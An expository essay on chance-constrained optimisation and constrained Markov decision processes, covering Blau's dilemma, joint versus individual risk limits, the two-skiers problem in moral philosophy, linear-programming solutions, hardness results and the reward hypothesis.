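Chance limits are harder to compute with because they can make the feasible set non-convex. Suppose a depot has ten spare batteries. On 8 per cent of days the northern town needs all ten, on another 8 per cent the southern town does, and otherwise neither needs any. If the depot may fall short on 10 per cent of days, it can send all ten to either town, but sending five to each, the midpoint of those two plans, fails on 16 per cent of days. *Chance constrained sets approximation* (2021) notes that the feasible set is convex only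 in special cases, such as a single limit with normally distributed uncertainty, and that convex substitutes such as CVaR tend to be overcautious. A driver who used CVaR to enforce the 10 per cent chance limit would take the valley road and lose ten minutes.

When the charge needed is normally distributed, a chance limit is equivalent to a safety margin. With a standard deviation of 3 kWh, a 5 per cent tolerance means planning for an average need 4.9 kWh below the battery's capacity. The margin rises to 7.0 kWh for a 1 per cent tolerance and 9.3 kWh for one in a thousand. The company's earlier 5 kWh reserve could therefore represent a chance limit of about 5 per cent. No margin would be enough for a limit that must never be broken, because a normal distribution has no maximum, so such a limit always depends on which cases the modeller leaves out.

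### Heating oil and the weather

*Chance-constrained programming*, which is optimisation under limits that must hold with at least a stated probability, began with a requirement that could not always be met. Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972), in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, recount how Charnes, Cooper and Symonds had to plan the manufacture, storage and distribution of heating oil for Standard Oil of New Jersey. They first modelled the weather as an opponent in a game, which meant preparing for the worst it could do, but "clairvoyant malevolence" didn't seem a good description of weather. The company's policy was to meet all demand, yet the weather could create more demand than the company could supply, and had already done so several times. No plan could meet demand in every case, so they instead set a minimum probability of meeting it.

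In their general formulation, the planner chooses a *decision rule*, which gives an action for each set of observations the planner might have made by the time of acting. A rule may ignore all observations or respond to those made so far. Unlike a fixed plan, a rule that responds to observations raises the question of whether the chance limit applies to the rule as a whole or again after each observation.

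### Blau's dilemma

Free information normally can't make a planner worse off on average, because the planner can ignore it. The usual measure of information's value is the expected value of perfect information, which *The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming* defines as the expected increase in profit from knowing, when planning, how the uncertain events will turn out. No survey or forecast can be worth more than this.

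Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave an example with a chance limit in which perfect information had a negative value and partial information had a negative value closer to zero.

For example, a warehouse must keep its probability of running out of stock to at most 10 per cent, and the probability of high demand is exactly 10 per cent. Cheap stock costs 1 and runs out only if demand is high, while ample stock costs 10 and never runs out. With no further information about demand, the warehouse buys cheap stock at a cost of 1 and just meets the limit.

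Suppose the warehouse learns the demand in advance, and the limit applies again once it knows. If demand will be low, cheap stock still meets the limit. If demand will be high, cheap stock is certain to run out, so the warehouse must buy ample stock. The average cost is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9. Perfect information therefore has a value of −0.9, and a manager who looks only at stock costs would pay up to 0.9 to avoid receiving it.

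A forecast that catches half of the high-demand periods, with no false alarms, leads the warehouse to buy ample stock 5 per cent of the time. The average cost is 1.45 and the forecast's value is −0.45, which matches Blau's ordering. But nearly useless forecasts can do far worse. If a forecast moves the probability of high demand to 9.9 per cent half the time and to 10.1 per cent the other half, the warehouse has to buy ample stock half the time, and the average cost is 5.5.

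### Applying the limit to the whole plan

Charnes and Cooper (1975), in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in "Stochastic Programming" and Bayesian Decision Analysis*, disputed that there was a dilemma. The most useful reply uses the distinction between total and conditional probability limits, which Charnes and colleagues had drawn three years earlier. A conditional limit applies after each message, as in the warehouse example, while a total limit applies once, to the probability that the whole decision rule fails. The rule "buy cheap stock whatever the message" fails 10 per cent of the time, so it still meets a total limit. It costs 1, so the information is worth zero instead of −0.9.

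Under a total limit, free information never has a negative value, because a rule that ignores it is as feasible as before. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) finds that the same is true when a decision maker works with a range of probabilities instead of a single one, as long as policies that ignore the information remain available. If the decision maker has to act on the information, its value can be negative.

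A total limit can also make information very useful. If high demand has a probability of 20 per cent, a warehouse that can't predict demand has to buy ample stock every time, at a cost of 10, unless it is allowed to choose at random. With perfect information, it can buy ample stock in half of the high-demand periods and cheap stock the rest of the time. It then runs out exactly 10 per cent of the time, at an average cost of 1.9. Under a conditional limit, it would need ample stock in every high-demand period, and the average cost would be 2.8.

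The trouble with this rule is that, half of the times when the manager knows demand will be high, he or she must still buy cheap stock and wait to run out. A heating-oil supplier would have to let houses go cold in a winter when it knew demand would be high. Many people who would accept a 10 per cent gamble would not accept this, and the manager may well abandon the plan when the message arrives. The total limit solves the problem with information by permitting failures that the planner can foresee and prevent.

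### What is left of the dilemma

The later exchange was about whether a chance limit can fit into Bayesian decision theory, which ranks choices by their average utility. Jagannathan (1985), in *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models*, used a utility function under which information behaved normally. LaValle (1987), in *Response to "Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models"*, objected that Jagannathan's problem wasn't equivalent to the chance-limited one, so it couldn't refute examples like Blau's. Jagannathan (1987), in *Response*, answered that LaValle had relied on a misstated result, and gave a counterexample. Nau (1987), in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*, then used one of Jagannathan's own numerical examples to show that the value of information is difficult to explain within chance-constrained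 programming.

LaValle has a point about equivalence, whatever the merits of the technical dispute. If running out of stock has a fixed cost, each extra percentage point of risk is equally bad. A chance limit treats the first ten points as free and forbids the eleventh. (Whether some other utility function could reproduce a limit is a question for later.)

The value of −0.9 in the warehouse example seems to be negative because it includes the cost of the extra stock but not the benefit of reducing the failure rate from 10 per cent to zero. Ample stock costs 9 more than cheap stock, so a manager who switches to it at a 10 per cent risk behaves as if running out cost 90. If we include that cost, the average total is 1 + 0.1 × 90 = 10 without information and 1.9 with perfect information, which is therefore worth 8.1. So although Blau's example is no reason to avoid information, it is a good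 reason not to use the objective of a chance-limited problem to value it.

Hogan, Morris and Thompson went further in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (1981), calling the method "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". They compared it with stochastic programming with recourse, which models what the planner does after a shortage and what that costs. If the warehouse could buy emergency supplies for 20 whenever it ran out, cheap stock would cost 3 on average and perfect information would save 1.1. Charnes and Cooper replied in *Response to "Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming"* (1983) that the critics' example was artificial and their analysis of it wrong. In *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response* (1984), Hogan, Morris and Thompson considered these objections tangential to their conclusions.

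Recourse is the better model if someone can estimate the cost of a shortage. Standard Oil's shortages had required extraordinary measures outside the company's control, and the cost of those measures would have been hard to estimate. A chance limit doesn't require a cost estimate, but without one the modeller can't tell whether a 10 per cent tolerance is too high or too low.

### Owners who would rather not know

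Regulators often apply limits each time new information arrives. A typical safety rule requires the owner of a structure to repair it if the estimated probability of failure exceeds a threshold. *Information avoidance and overvaluation under epistemic constraints* (Pozzi, Malings and Minca, 2020) works out how such a rule affects an owner's interest in inspections.

In their example, a failure costs the owner three times as much as a repair, so the owner would repair only above a failure probability of one third. Society puts the cost of a failure at ten times that of a repair and therefore requires a repair above 10 per cent. An owner whose estimate is just below 10 per cent has reason to avoid even a free inspection, because it might raise the estimate and force a repair. With the inspection method they model, the owner would pay up to 14 per cent of the repair cost to prevent the inspection.

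For an inspection that reveals almost nothing, the figure rises to 35 per cent. At a 10 per cent risk, doing nothing costs the owner 0.3 repairs on average, and a forced repair costs 1. The inspection is about as likely to raise the risk estimate slightly as to lower it, so the owner faces an even chance of losing 0.7 repairs. An owner just above the threshold would pay the same amount to have the inspection, in the hope of getting below the threshold.

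Pozzi and colleagues also cite a real case of information avoidance, an environmental clean-up where field sampling was limited to reduce the chance of contradicting a computer model that predicted success. *Information Avoidance and Overvaluation in Sequential Decision Making under Epistemic Constraints* (Li and Pozzi, 2021) shows that avoidance can also arise when owners inspect and repair an asset repeatedly.

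A total limit is little help here, because the regulator has to decide about this structure on today's evidence. Pozzi and colleagues propose changing the owner's costs instead. A penalty for failure of seven times the cost of a repair would raise the owner's loss to ten times that cost, the same as society's. The owner would then choose to repair whenever the probability of failure was above 10 per cent, without any rule. They also calculate a version that pays for itself, which combines a penalty of about four times the repair cost with a 30 per cent subsidy for repairs. In both versions, financial incentives replace the limit, and more information no longer hurts the owner.

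Limits on what actually happens don't cause this problem. The rule "Never send the van on a route that needs more than 45 kWh" is equivalent to an infinite penalty for running flat. Information can only rule out possible cases, so a route that was safe in all of them remains safe. Limits on averages and on CVaR can cause the same problem as chance limits if they apply again after each message. For example, the motorway meets a 45 kWh limit on average energy use until the driver learns that there is a headwind.

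### How small permitted risks add up

Suppose a delivery company allows each trip a 1 per cent chance of running flat. Over 100 independent trips, the probability of at least one failure is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent,

even though every trip respects its own limit. Charnes and colleagues call limits on separate conditions *individual* chance limits, and a limit on the probability that any of them fails a *joint* chance limit.

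The joint risk also depends on how the failures are related. If the only danger is a gale that would strand every van, the chance of any failure is 1 per cent. If failures never coincide, one of the 100 trips is certain to fail. The average number of failures is one however the risks are related, so a limit on that average is easier to apply when nobody knows the relationship.

The company can keep the joint risk below 1 per cent, whether or not the failures are related, by allowing each trip a risk of 0.01 per cent, because the chance of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the separate chances. With a standard deviation of 3 kWh, this raises each van's safety margin from 7.0 to 11.2 kWh. The right tolerance for a trip therefore depends on how many trips the company makes, which the driver may have no way of knowing.

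For large institutions, the joint risk is close to certainty. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, points out that any court system that convicts on less than certainty will almost certainly punish some innocent people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* makes a similar point about governments that permit polluting technologies, and concludes that a fixed limit on the probability of ever harming an innocent person is unworkable for such governments. It quotes a different test from Sven Ove Hansson, under which a risk to someone is acceptable only if it belongs to an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

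### The two skiers

Some moral theories contain absolute prohibitions, such as never killing an innocent person whatever good it would do. Almost any act has some chance of killing someone, so these theories need an account of risk. A prohibition that covered every risk would rule out driving a friend to the airport, while one that applied only when the agent was sure of killing someone would almost never apply. The remaining option is to prohibit acts whose chance of killing someone exceeds some limit, which philosophers call a threshold view.

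Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argue that threshold views are inconsistent. In their example, two skiers are heading down different slopes, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless someone shoots that skier. It is right to kill a deliberate attacker to save others, but absolutely forbidden to kill someone who doesn't realise the danger. If the threshold is 10 per cent and each skier has an independent 6 per cent chance of being innocent, each shot is permissible. But the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.94², or about 11.6 per cent, so shooting both is forbidden.

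A defender could say that the threshold applies only to single acts. But if a marksman killed both skiers with one bullet, that would be a single act with an 11.6 per cent risk, and the number of bullets surely makes no moral difference.

The two verdicts come from what engineers call an individual and a joint chance limit, and a theory can avoid the conflict by using only the joint one. The marksman may then shoot either skier but not both, regardless of how many bullets are used. This is consistent but harsh, since ten people die because the marksman has already used most of the permitted risk on the other slope. The theory also needs a rule for which acts count towards the same limit. If the limit covers a lifetime, years of ordinary driving might use up the permitted risk.

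Aboodi, Borer and Enoch replied in 2008 that the threshold should apply separately to each person at risk. Neither skier faces more than a 6 per cent chance of wrongful death, so the marksman may shoot both. Critics found two problems with this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Small risks to a *single* person can add up in the same way, and the rule allows putting many people just below the threshold but not one person just above it. With a threshold of 10 per cent, it would allow a 9 per cent risk to each of 100 people, nine of whom would die on average, but forbid an 11 per cent risk to one.

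Another objection is that any particular threshold is arbitrary. Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, derives one from the weak principle that it is wrong to choose an option if another is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. In his example, someone with a ticket to a big game is unsure whether they promised to help a friend paint a house. If the duty to keep promises is absolute, keeping one is better than any game, and breaking one is worse than any afternoon of painting. When the probability that they promised is at least 50 per cent, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach every level of value, so going to the game is wrong. Below 50 per cent, the game is more likely to turn out at least as well as an enjoyable afternoon, so the principle no longer rules it out. This answers the objection in simple cases, but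 50 per cent is a very high threshold for the risk of killing an innocent person. Tarsney also admits that his answer to the skiers case is intuitively imperfect.

If the prohibition took priority over everything else, as in lexicographic choice, we would have to minimise the risk of a violation whatever else we had to give up. Lee-Stronach avoids this by ignoring very small probabilities. But Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that any such rule depends on how we divide up the possibilities. For instance, the rule might count a 1 per cent risk of a fatal accident but ignore that risk if it is split into ten separate kinds of accident at 0.1 per cent each.

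Other philosophers, including Lazar, Lee-Stronach and Black, replace the threshold with a fixed negative value for killing an innocent person, such as −1,000, and cap the value of saving lives at, for example, 100. No number of lives saved can then justify a certain killing, but saving enough people can justify a risk of up to 10 per cent. Suppose saving ten people is worth 70 and saving twenty is worth 91. A 6 per cent risk of killing an innocent person subtracts 60, so the first shot is worth taking. The second adds 21 and subtracts another 60, so it isn't. One bullet that killed both skiers would score 91 − 120 = −29, which is also worse than doing nothing. The verdicts are consistent because the second shot has to be worthwhile given the first. But the second ten people are still left to die, now because their lives count for less under the theory once the marksman has saved the others.

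## What changes when decisions follow one another?

So far, the driver has picked a whole route before setting off. In many problems, decision makers can choose again after each step, when they have used part of the allowance and face less uncertainty. For example, a warehouse reorders every week, and a driver who meets a headwind can change roads at the next village. The standard model for such choices is the *Markov decision process* (MDP).

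### The model, with and without limits

An MDP has a set of states, and each state offers some actions. An action brings a reward and moves the process to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. For the driver, a state could be a place and the weather there, and an action could be the next road. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every situation, and a *randomised* policy may choose the action by lot. The *expected return* of a policy is the average, over everything chance may do, of

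r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a discount factor, at least 0 and below 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

With a single reward, some policy that uses neither randomness nor memory is best from every starting state. This follows from Bellman's principle that, whatever has happened so far, the rest of a best plan must be a best plan from the current state. A computer can therefore find the best action in each state by adding each action's reward to the expected discounted value of the next state and choosing the action with the highest total.

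A *constrained* MDP has several rewards. The decision maker maximises the expected return from one while keeping the expected return from each of the others at or above a set level. Budgets can be included as constraints too, because a cost is a negative reward. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, gives the example of a government that wants to slow the spread of a virus while keeping the economy productive.

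### A best policy that draws lots

Szepesvári uses a very small example with two states, left and right.

| State | Action | First reward (objective) | Second reward (limited) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Stay | 0 | 0 |
| Left | Move right | 1 | −1 |
| Right | Stay | 1 | 1 |

The expected return from the second reward must be at least zero. To keep the arithmetic short, let γ be zero, so that only the first step counts, and suppose the process starts on the left with probability 0.8. The only decision is how often to stay there. If the policy stays with probability p, the two expected returns are

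first: 0.8(1 − p) + 0.2,
second: −0.8(1 − p) + 0.2.

The second return is at least zero when p, the probability of staying, is at least 0.75. The first return falls as p rises, so the best policy stays with probability 0.75 and earns 0.4. Without randomisation, there are only two policies. Always moving would earn 1, but it gives a second return of −0.6, which violates the limit. Always staying satisfies the limit and earns 0.2, half of what the randomised policy earns.

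The best policy also depends on where the process is likely to start.

| Probability of starting on the left | Best probability of staying there | Expected return | Best return without lots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1/3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 3/4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When the process is on the left, the decision maker always has the same two actions with the same rewards. Yet the best choice there depends on the probability that the process started on the right, even though that probability can no longer affect what happens. This is because the limit is a total limit in the earlier sense, so the surplus of the second reward from starts on the right offsets the policy's moves from the left. A conditional limit, applied again once the starting state is known, would rule out those moves.

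### Occupancy measures and the linear programme

In a longer problem, trying every policy is impractical. With 1,000 states and 10 actions in each, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ policies, even excluding those that choose actions at random or depend on earlier events. But two policies have the same expected returns if they share the same expected discounted frequency for each action in each state, so it is enough to choose those frequencies.

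The *occupancy measure* of a policy gives each pair of state s and action a the weight

x(s, a) = (1 − γ) × the sum over t of γᵗ × the probability of being in s and taking a at step t.

The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1. Suppose γ is 0.5, the process starts on the left, and a policy stays there or moves right with equal probability at each step. Staying on the left, moving right, and staying on the right then each have weight 1/3. The first reward is 1 for moving right and for staying on the right, so its expected return is (1/3 + 1/3)/(1 − 0.5), or 4/3.

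Not every set of weights belongs to a policy, because the process can only leave a state as often as it enters it. If μ(s) is the probability of starting in s and P(s | s′, a′) is the probability that action a′ in state s′ leads to s, the problem is to

maximise the sum of x(s, a) r₀(s, a),

subject to

- for every state s, the sum over a of x(s, a) = (1 − γ)μ(s) + γ × the sum over s′ and a′ of x(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′);
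- for every limit i, the sum of x(s, a) rᵢ(s, a) ≥ (1 − γ)θᵢ;
- no weight is negative.

r₀ is now the reward function of the objective, rᵢ is the reward function of limit i, and θᵢ is the level that the expected return under rᵢ must reach. The objective, equations and limits are all linear in x, so this is a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 3 limits, the program has 10,000 variables and 1,003 equations and limits.

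The solution gives the policy directly. In state s, the policy takes action a with probability x(s, a) divided by the total weight of s. In the two-state example with γ at zero, the left state has a total weight of 0.8 and the right state 0.2. The limit allows a weight of at most 0.2 on moving right, which leaves 0.6 for staying, so the policy stays in the left state with probability 0.6/0.8, or 0.75.

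The same division shows that memory doesn't help here. Dividing the weights of any policy in this way, even one that uses the past, gives a *stationary* policy, meaning one that depends only on the current state. This policy has the same weights as the original, and therefore the same expected returns.

The policy also needs little randomisation. A linear program has a best solution with at most one non-zero variable for each equation or limit. Each state the process visits needs one of these variables, so n limits leave at most n extra, and the policy has to randomise in at most n states. It may still return to one of those states repeatedly and choose at random each time. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (Feinberg and Shwartz, 1996) describes best policies for which the number of limits also bounds the amount of randomisation along any one run of the process.

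### Why the right price is not enough

Since the problem is linear, there is no duality gap. But Szepesvári uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that one can therefore find the right multiplier and solve an ordinary MDP whose reward is the weighted sum of the rewards.

In the two-state example with a 0.8 chance of starting on the left, let the multiplier λ be the penalty per unit of the second reward. Moving right then earns 1 − λ and staying on the left earns 0. If λ is below 1, the best policy always moves, which breaks the limit. If λ is above 1, it always stays and earns 0.2. The correct multiplier is 1, which gives a bound of 0.4, equal to the return of the best feasible policy. But moving and staying are then equally good, so every policy solves the penalised problem, including both the best feasible policy, which stays with probability 0.75, and the one that always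 moves.

In the van example, no price selected route B because B was behind the line between A and C. The failure here is different, because the best policy is on the line and ties with everything else on it. An ordinary MDP always has a best policy that doesn't draw lots, and standard software will usually return one of those. If every feasible policy that doesn't draw lots is worse than the best one, as in this example, the software's answer will either break the limit or earn less than it could have within the limit.

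Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob picks each option a third of the time, Alice wins as often as she loses whatever she plays, so she could always play rock. But Bob could then switch to paper. She leaves him nothing to exploit only if she also plays each option a third of the time. Similarly, the policy must leave no reason to change the weight on the constraint.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two limits. A robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and should spend as much time as possible at a base between them. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. If it chooses by tossing a coin at every step, it spends a third of its time in each place, which is the most the limits allow at the base.

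No weights on the three places make this policy the only best one. If either region counts for more than the base, the robot settles permanently in one region. If neither region counts for more than the base and at least one counts for less, at least one region gets too little time. If all three places count equally, every policy scores the same.

One remedy is to adjust the policy together with a penalty weight, which rises when the policy misses the limit and falls when there is slack. Szepesvári argues that the weight must adjust much faster than the policy. In a simulation with one state and two actions, the limit required taking the first action at least half the time. With the weight adjusting faster, the policy settled on taking that action half the time. With the speeds reversed, it kept swinging between always taking it and never taking it. According to Szepesvári, nearly all papers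 that use two speeds had them reversed, though he had not seen a complete proof that his own version works.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues let the policy swing. Their method keeps updating the prices while the robot is working, so a region that it has neglected becomes more valuable until the robot goes there. They prove that under standard assumptions the long-run averages meet the limits with probability one, and that the return is close to the best. The updates can't stop, however, because the policy in use at any one moment may be far from feasible. (How well such methods work when a system has to learn from experience is a question for later, as is the broader claim that a single reward can express any goal.)

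### Doing without lots

Randomising can be hard to defend. Szepesvári mentions a website that chooses at random what each customer sees, and self-driving cars, where engineers have to explain and reproduce what the system did. But requiring a stationary policy that doesn't randomise means choosing between indivisible options again, which makes the problem NP-hard.

Feinberg (2000), in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles*, proved this using the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a map has a *Hamiltonian cycle*, a round trip that visits every place exactly once. Szepesvári's version of the proof makes each place a state and each road out of it an action. Leaving the depot earns a reward of 1, every other action earns 0, and γ is one half.

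A stationary policy without lots takes the same road every time it leaves a given place. If it first returns to the depot after m steps, it repeats that loop forever and earns

1 + (1/2)ᵐ + (1/2)²ᵐ + … = 1/(1 − (1/2)ᵐ).

On a map with four places, the possible values are as follows.

| First return to the depot | Expected return |
|---|---|
| After 2 steps | 4/3 ≈ 1.333 |
| After 3 steps | 8/7 ≈ 1.143 |
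| After 4 steps | 16/15 ≈ 1.067 |
| Never | 1 |

Suppose two limits require the return to be at least 16/15 and at most 16/15. Only a loop of four steps satisfies both. The loop can't visit any place twice before returning to the depot, because the policy would then repeat a smaller loop and never get back, so it is a Hamiltonian cycle. A fast way to check whether there is a feasible policy that doesn't draw lots would therefore also be a fast way to check whether any given map has a Hamiltonian cycle.

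The question is no longer hard if the policy can draw lots. Suppose the map has a two-step loop and another loop that never returns to the depot. A policy can pick the first with probability 1/5 and the second with probability 4/5. Its expected return is 1/5 × 4/3 + 4/5 × 1 = 16/15, and it never makes the full tour. Blends of loops meet these limits on average, as blends of A and C met the van's limit, without solving the hard problem.

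### A limit that is already partly spent

Limits on averages also break Bellman's principle. Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, shows that the single best policy from the start may not be the best from a state it later reaches. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, work through his example, in which the process may spend at most 12.5 per cent of its time in bad states on average. With probability one half, it goes straight to a region where it earns nothing and spends 20 per cent of its time in bad states. Otherwise it reaches a junction with two options. One pays $10 a step, and the other pays $20 a step but has bad states 10 per cent of the time.

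Someone who started at the junction would take the $20 option, since 10 per cent is within the limit. For someone who started earlier, the same choice would bring the average to 15 per cent (half of 20 plus half of 10), which is over the limit, so that person must take the $10 option.

Chong and colleagues preserve a form of the principle by changing the limit as the process moves. The unlucky half uses more than its share of the original limit, which leaves a limit of 5 per cent at the junction, and the $10 option is best under that limit. They concede that this is unlikely to satisfy Haviv, because the decision maker at the junction gives up $10 a step because of a region that the process can no longer enter. They also warn that in other problems the limit may become unreasonably loose in states that the process seldom reaches.

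Haviv prefers a limit on each run of the process. Ross and Varadarajan (1989), in *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints*, had studied this kind of limit, which requires the long-run average cost to stay below a set level with probability one. In some classes of problem it is equivalent to a limit on the expected average, but in many others the two limits lead to different best policies. At Haviv's junction it would allow the $20 option, but from the original starting point it would rule out every policy, because half of all runs end up at 20 per cent under any policy. Chong and colleagues sensibly conclude that a limit should cover only what the decision maker can control.

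Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, require that the expected cost of the rest of the process always stay within a bound set by the current state, whatever has happened so far. This requirement is meant for cases such as a robot entering a narrow passage near people. The robot's risk of collision from there on should be acceptable, however safe the earlier part of the trip was.

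Under this kind of limit, a policy that remembers earlier states can earn more reward than one that doesn't. In their example, the process starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability and then moves to state 3, where the policy can take a reward of 1 at a cost of 1 or decline both. The expected future cost must be zero from state 1 but may be up to 1 from the other two states. A stationary policy's choice in state 3 can't depend on where the process began, so it must always decline the reward. A policy with memory can take the reward when the process began in state 2, which happens in half of all runs.

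Gan and Mandal prove that policies with memory are easier to find than stationary ones, even though the number of possible histories grows exponentially. Finding even an approximately best stationary policy is NP-hard, but for a fixed discount factor, a polynomial-time method finds a policy with memory that comes within any chosen error of the best return and exceeds each bound by at most a chosen amount.

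The method computes which combinations of future return and future cost are achievable from each state. It starts with all combinations in a range wide enough to include every achievable one. It then repeatedly removes those that break the state's bound or that no action can produce from the combinations still available at the next states. Rounding to a grid ensures that the process ends. To follow the policy, the decision maker needs to remember only one target combination, which is updated after each step. In the example, a decision maker who reaches state 3 from state 1 has a target of no return and no cost, while one who arrives from state 2 has a target return of 1 at a cost of 1.

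### Limits that nothing may ever exceed

A battery imposes an even stricter limit. In *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan and Zhu (2024) note that a car cannot run on "expected or future gas", so they require the total cost so far to be within the budget at every moment, with probability one. Recharging counts as a negative cost, but a plan that runs the battery flat before reaching a charger still breaks the constraint.

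The policy must now take into account what has already been used. Suppose the van has 45 kWh and the trip to the village uses 20 kWh in calm weather, which occurs 80 per cent of the time, and 30 kWh otherwise. From the village, a fast road takes 30 minutes and 25 kWh, and a slow one takes 40 minutes and 15 kWh, whatever the weather. A policy based only on the van's location must always take the slow road. If the policy also uses the battery level, it can take the fast road after a calm first leg and the slow road otherwise, so the second leg takes 32 minutes on average.

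McMahan and Zhu turn this into a general method. They make the amount spent part of the state, so that "at the village, 20 kWh used" and "at the village, 30 kWh used" are different states. They then delete every action that might take the total over the budget. This leaves an ordinary MDP without limits, which any standard method can solve.

When even a small chance of exceeding the budget is forbidden, a policy doesn't need to choose actions at random. Every action it might choose must be safe, so it can always take the most valuable of them and do at least as well. Under a limit on the average, however, a random mixture of actions can meet the limit even if one of them would break it alone.

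The drawback of this simple method is the number of states it needs. It is fast if the costs have few digits but, like the table for routes, slows down as they become more precise. The problem is NP-hard because it includes knapsack as the special case where each step offers one item, with its weight as the cost and its value as the reward. With two or more such limits, even finding a feasible policy is NP-hard, as it was for routes with two budgets.

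Limiting the average to a smaller budget doesn't help either. McMahan and Zhu show that the resulting policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best one, and there may be no policy within the smaller budget at all. The best return can also jump when the budget changes slightly, as the van's travel time did between 49 and 50 kWh.

### Accepting a small overrun

The solution is again to let the policy exceed its limits slightly. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) gives one method that handles limits on averages, chance limits and limits that must always hold, including versions that apply at every moment. It finds a policy whose return is at least as high as that of any policy within the limits, and which exceeds each limit by no more than a chosen ε. For a chance limit, this means that the probability of exceeding the budget by more than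 ε is at most the tolerance plus ε. It was the first polynomial-time method with any guarantee for chance limits, for policies that don't choose at random under several limits on averages, and for limits of different kinds in the same problem.

The method gives each state its own budget. When the policy takes an action, it also sets a budget for each possible next state, keeping the expected total within the current budget. Suppose the current budget is an expected cost of 10, an action costs 4, and two next states are equally likely. The policy can allot 2 to one and 10 to the other, because 4 + ½ × 2 + ½ × 10 = 10. In Haviv's example, the limit of 12.5 per cent splits in the same way into 20 per cent for the unlucky region and 5 per cent for the junction.

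Choosing the allotments is as hard as the knapsack problem, so McMahan sets them for one next state at a time and rounds the running total. This rounding causes the overrun.

This doesn't contradict the proof with Hamiltonian cycles, which needs extremely precise limits. On a map with 20 places, a full tour and a loop through 19 of them differ in expected return by about one millionth. A method with a tolerance of 0.001 can output the shorter loop.

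The guarantee holds if the costs aren't too large relative to the size of the problem and the number of limits is fixed. If the number of limits grows with the problem, even finding a policy that breaks none of them by more than ε is NP-hard. An algorithm that runs in polynomial time can also be slow. Under McMahan's bound, doubling the number of states multiplies the work by 64 with one limit and by 1,024 with two, and halving ε multiplies it by 8 and 64 respectively. In a test on knapsack problems, the method was faster than a textbook approximation scheme, but in rare cases it exceeded the budget, which the textbook scheme never did.

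### Limits on variance

An investor may want the highest average return with a cap on its variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The variance of a policy's return isn't a weighted sum of the policy's occupancy frequencies, so the linear program no longer applies. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) shows that the problem is NP-hard, even when policies can randomise and use memory.

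Their proof, like the one for routes, uses the task of splitting numbers into two groups with equal sums. With probability one half, the process ends at once and earns nothing. Otherwise it goes through one state for each number, where the policy either gains or loses that amount. The variance is zero only if the total is also zero in the second case, so the gains and losses must balance. For 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, the policy can gain the first three and lose the other two.

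The problem stays NP-hard, even when all the numbers are small, if the policy can't take past rewards into account. For policies that can, Mannor and Tsitsiklis give methods whose running time is polynomial in the size of the numbers. Fourteen years later, *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) said there was still no efficient way to solve the related problem of trading off the mean and variance of total reward over a fixed number of steps.

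A variance limit can also make odd behaviour optimal. Suppose the first step earns 0 or 1 with equal probability, the policy chooses whether to earn 0 or 1 at the second, and the variance of the total must be zero. The best policy takes the 1 only if the first step earned 0, so the total is always 1. Mannor and Tsitsiklis point out that a decision maker under such a limit may seek losses after unexpectedly large gains.

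## Can a goal with limits always be rewritten as a single reward?

Constrained MDPs would need no special methods if every goal with limits were equivalent to some single reward. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed something close to this equivalence in 2004. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward.

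In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári says the reward hypothesis can be read as a claim that a single reward is enough for any problem, or as advice that researchers may make the fastest progress by concentrating on problems with one objective. He thinks constrained MDPs count against the claim but not the advice, since many methods for handling limits work by solving a series of single-reward problems.

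### The axioms behind expected utility

Maximising an expected sum of rewards is a special case of maximising expected utility. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences have this form. They considered choices between lotteries, which give each outcome with a known probability, and used four axioms:

- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, the decision maker prefers one or is indifferent between them.
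- *Transitivity*: if P is at least as good as Q, and Q is at least as good as R, then P is at least as good as R.
- *Independence*: if P is better than Q, then a chance of P with R otherwise is better than the same chance of Q with R otherwise.
- *Continuity*: if P is better than Q and Q is better than R, then some lottery between P and R is exactly as good as Q.

Preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if each outcome can be given a number, its utility, so that one lottery is preferred to another exactly when its average utility is higher. Only the zero and the unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as with temperature.

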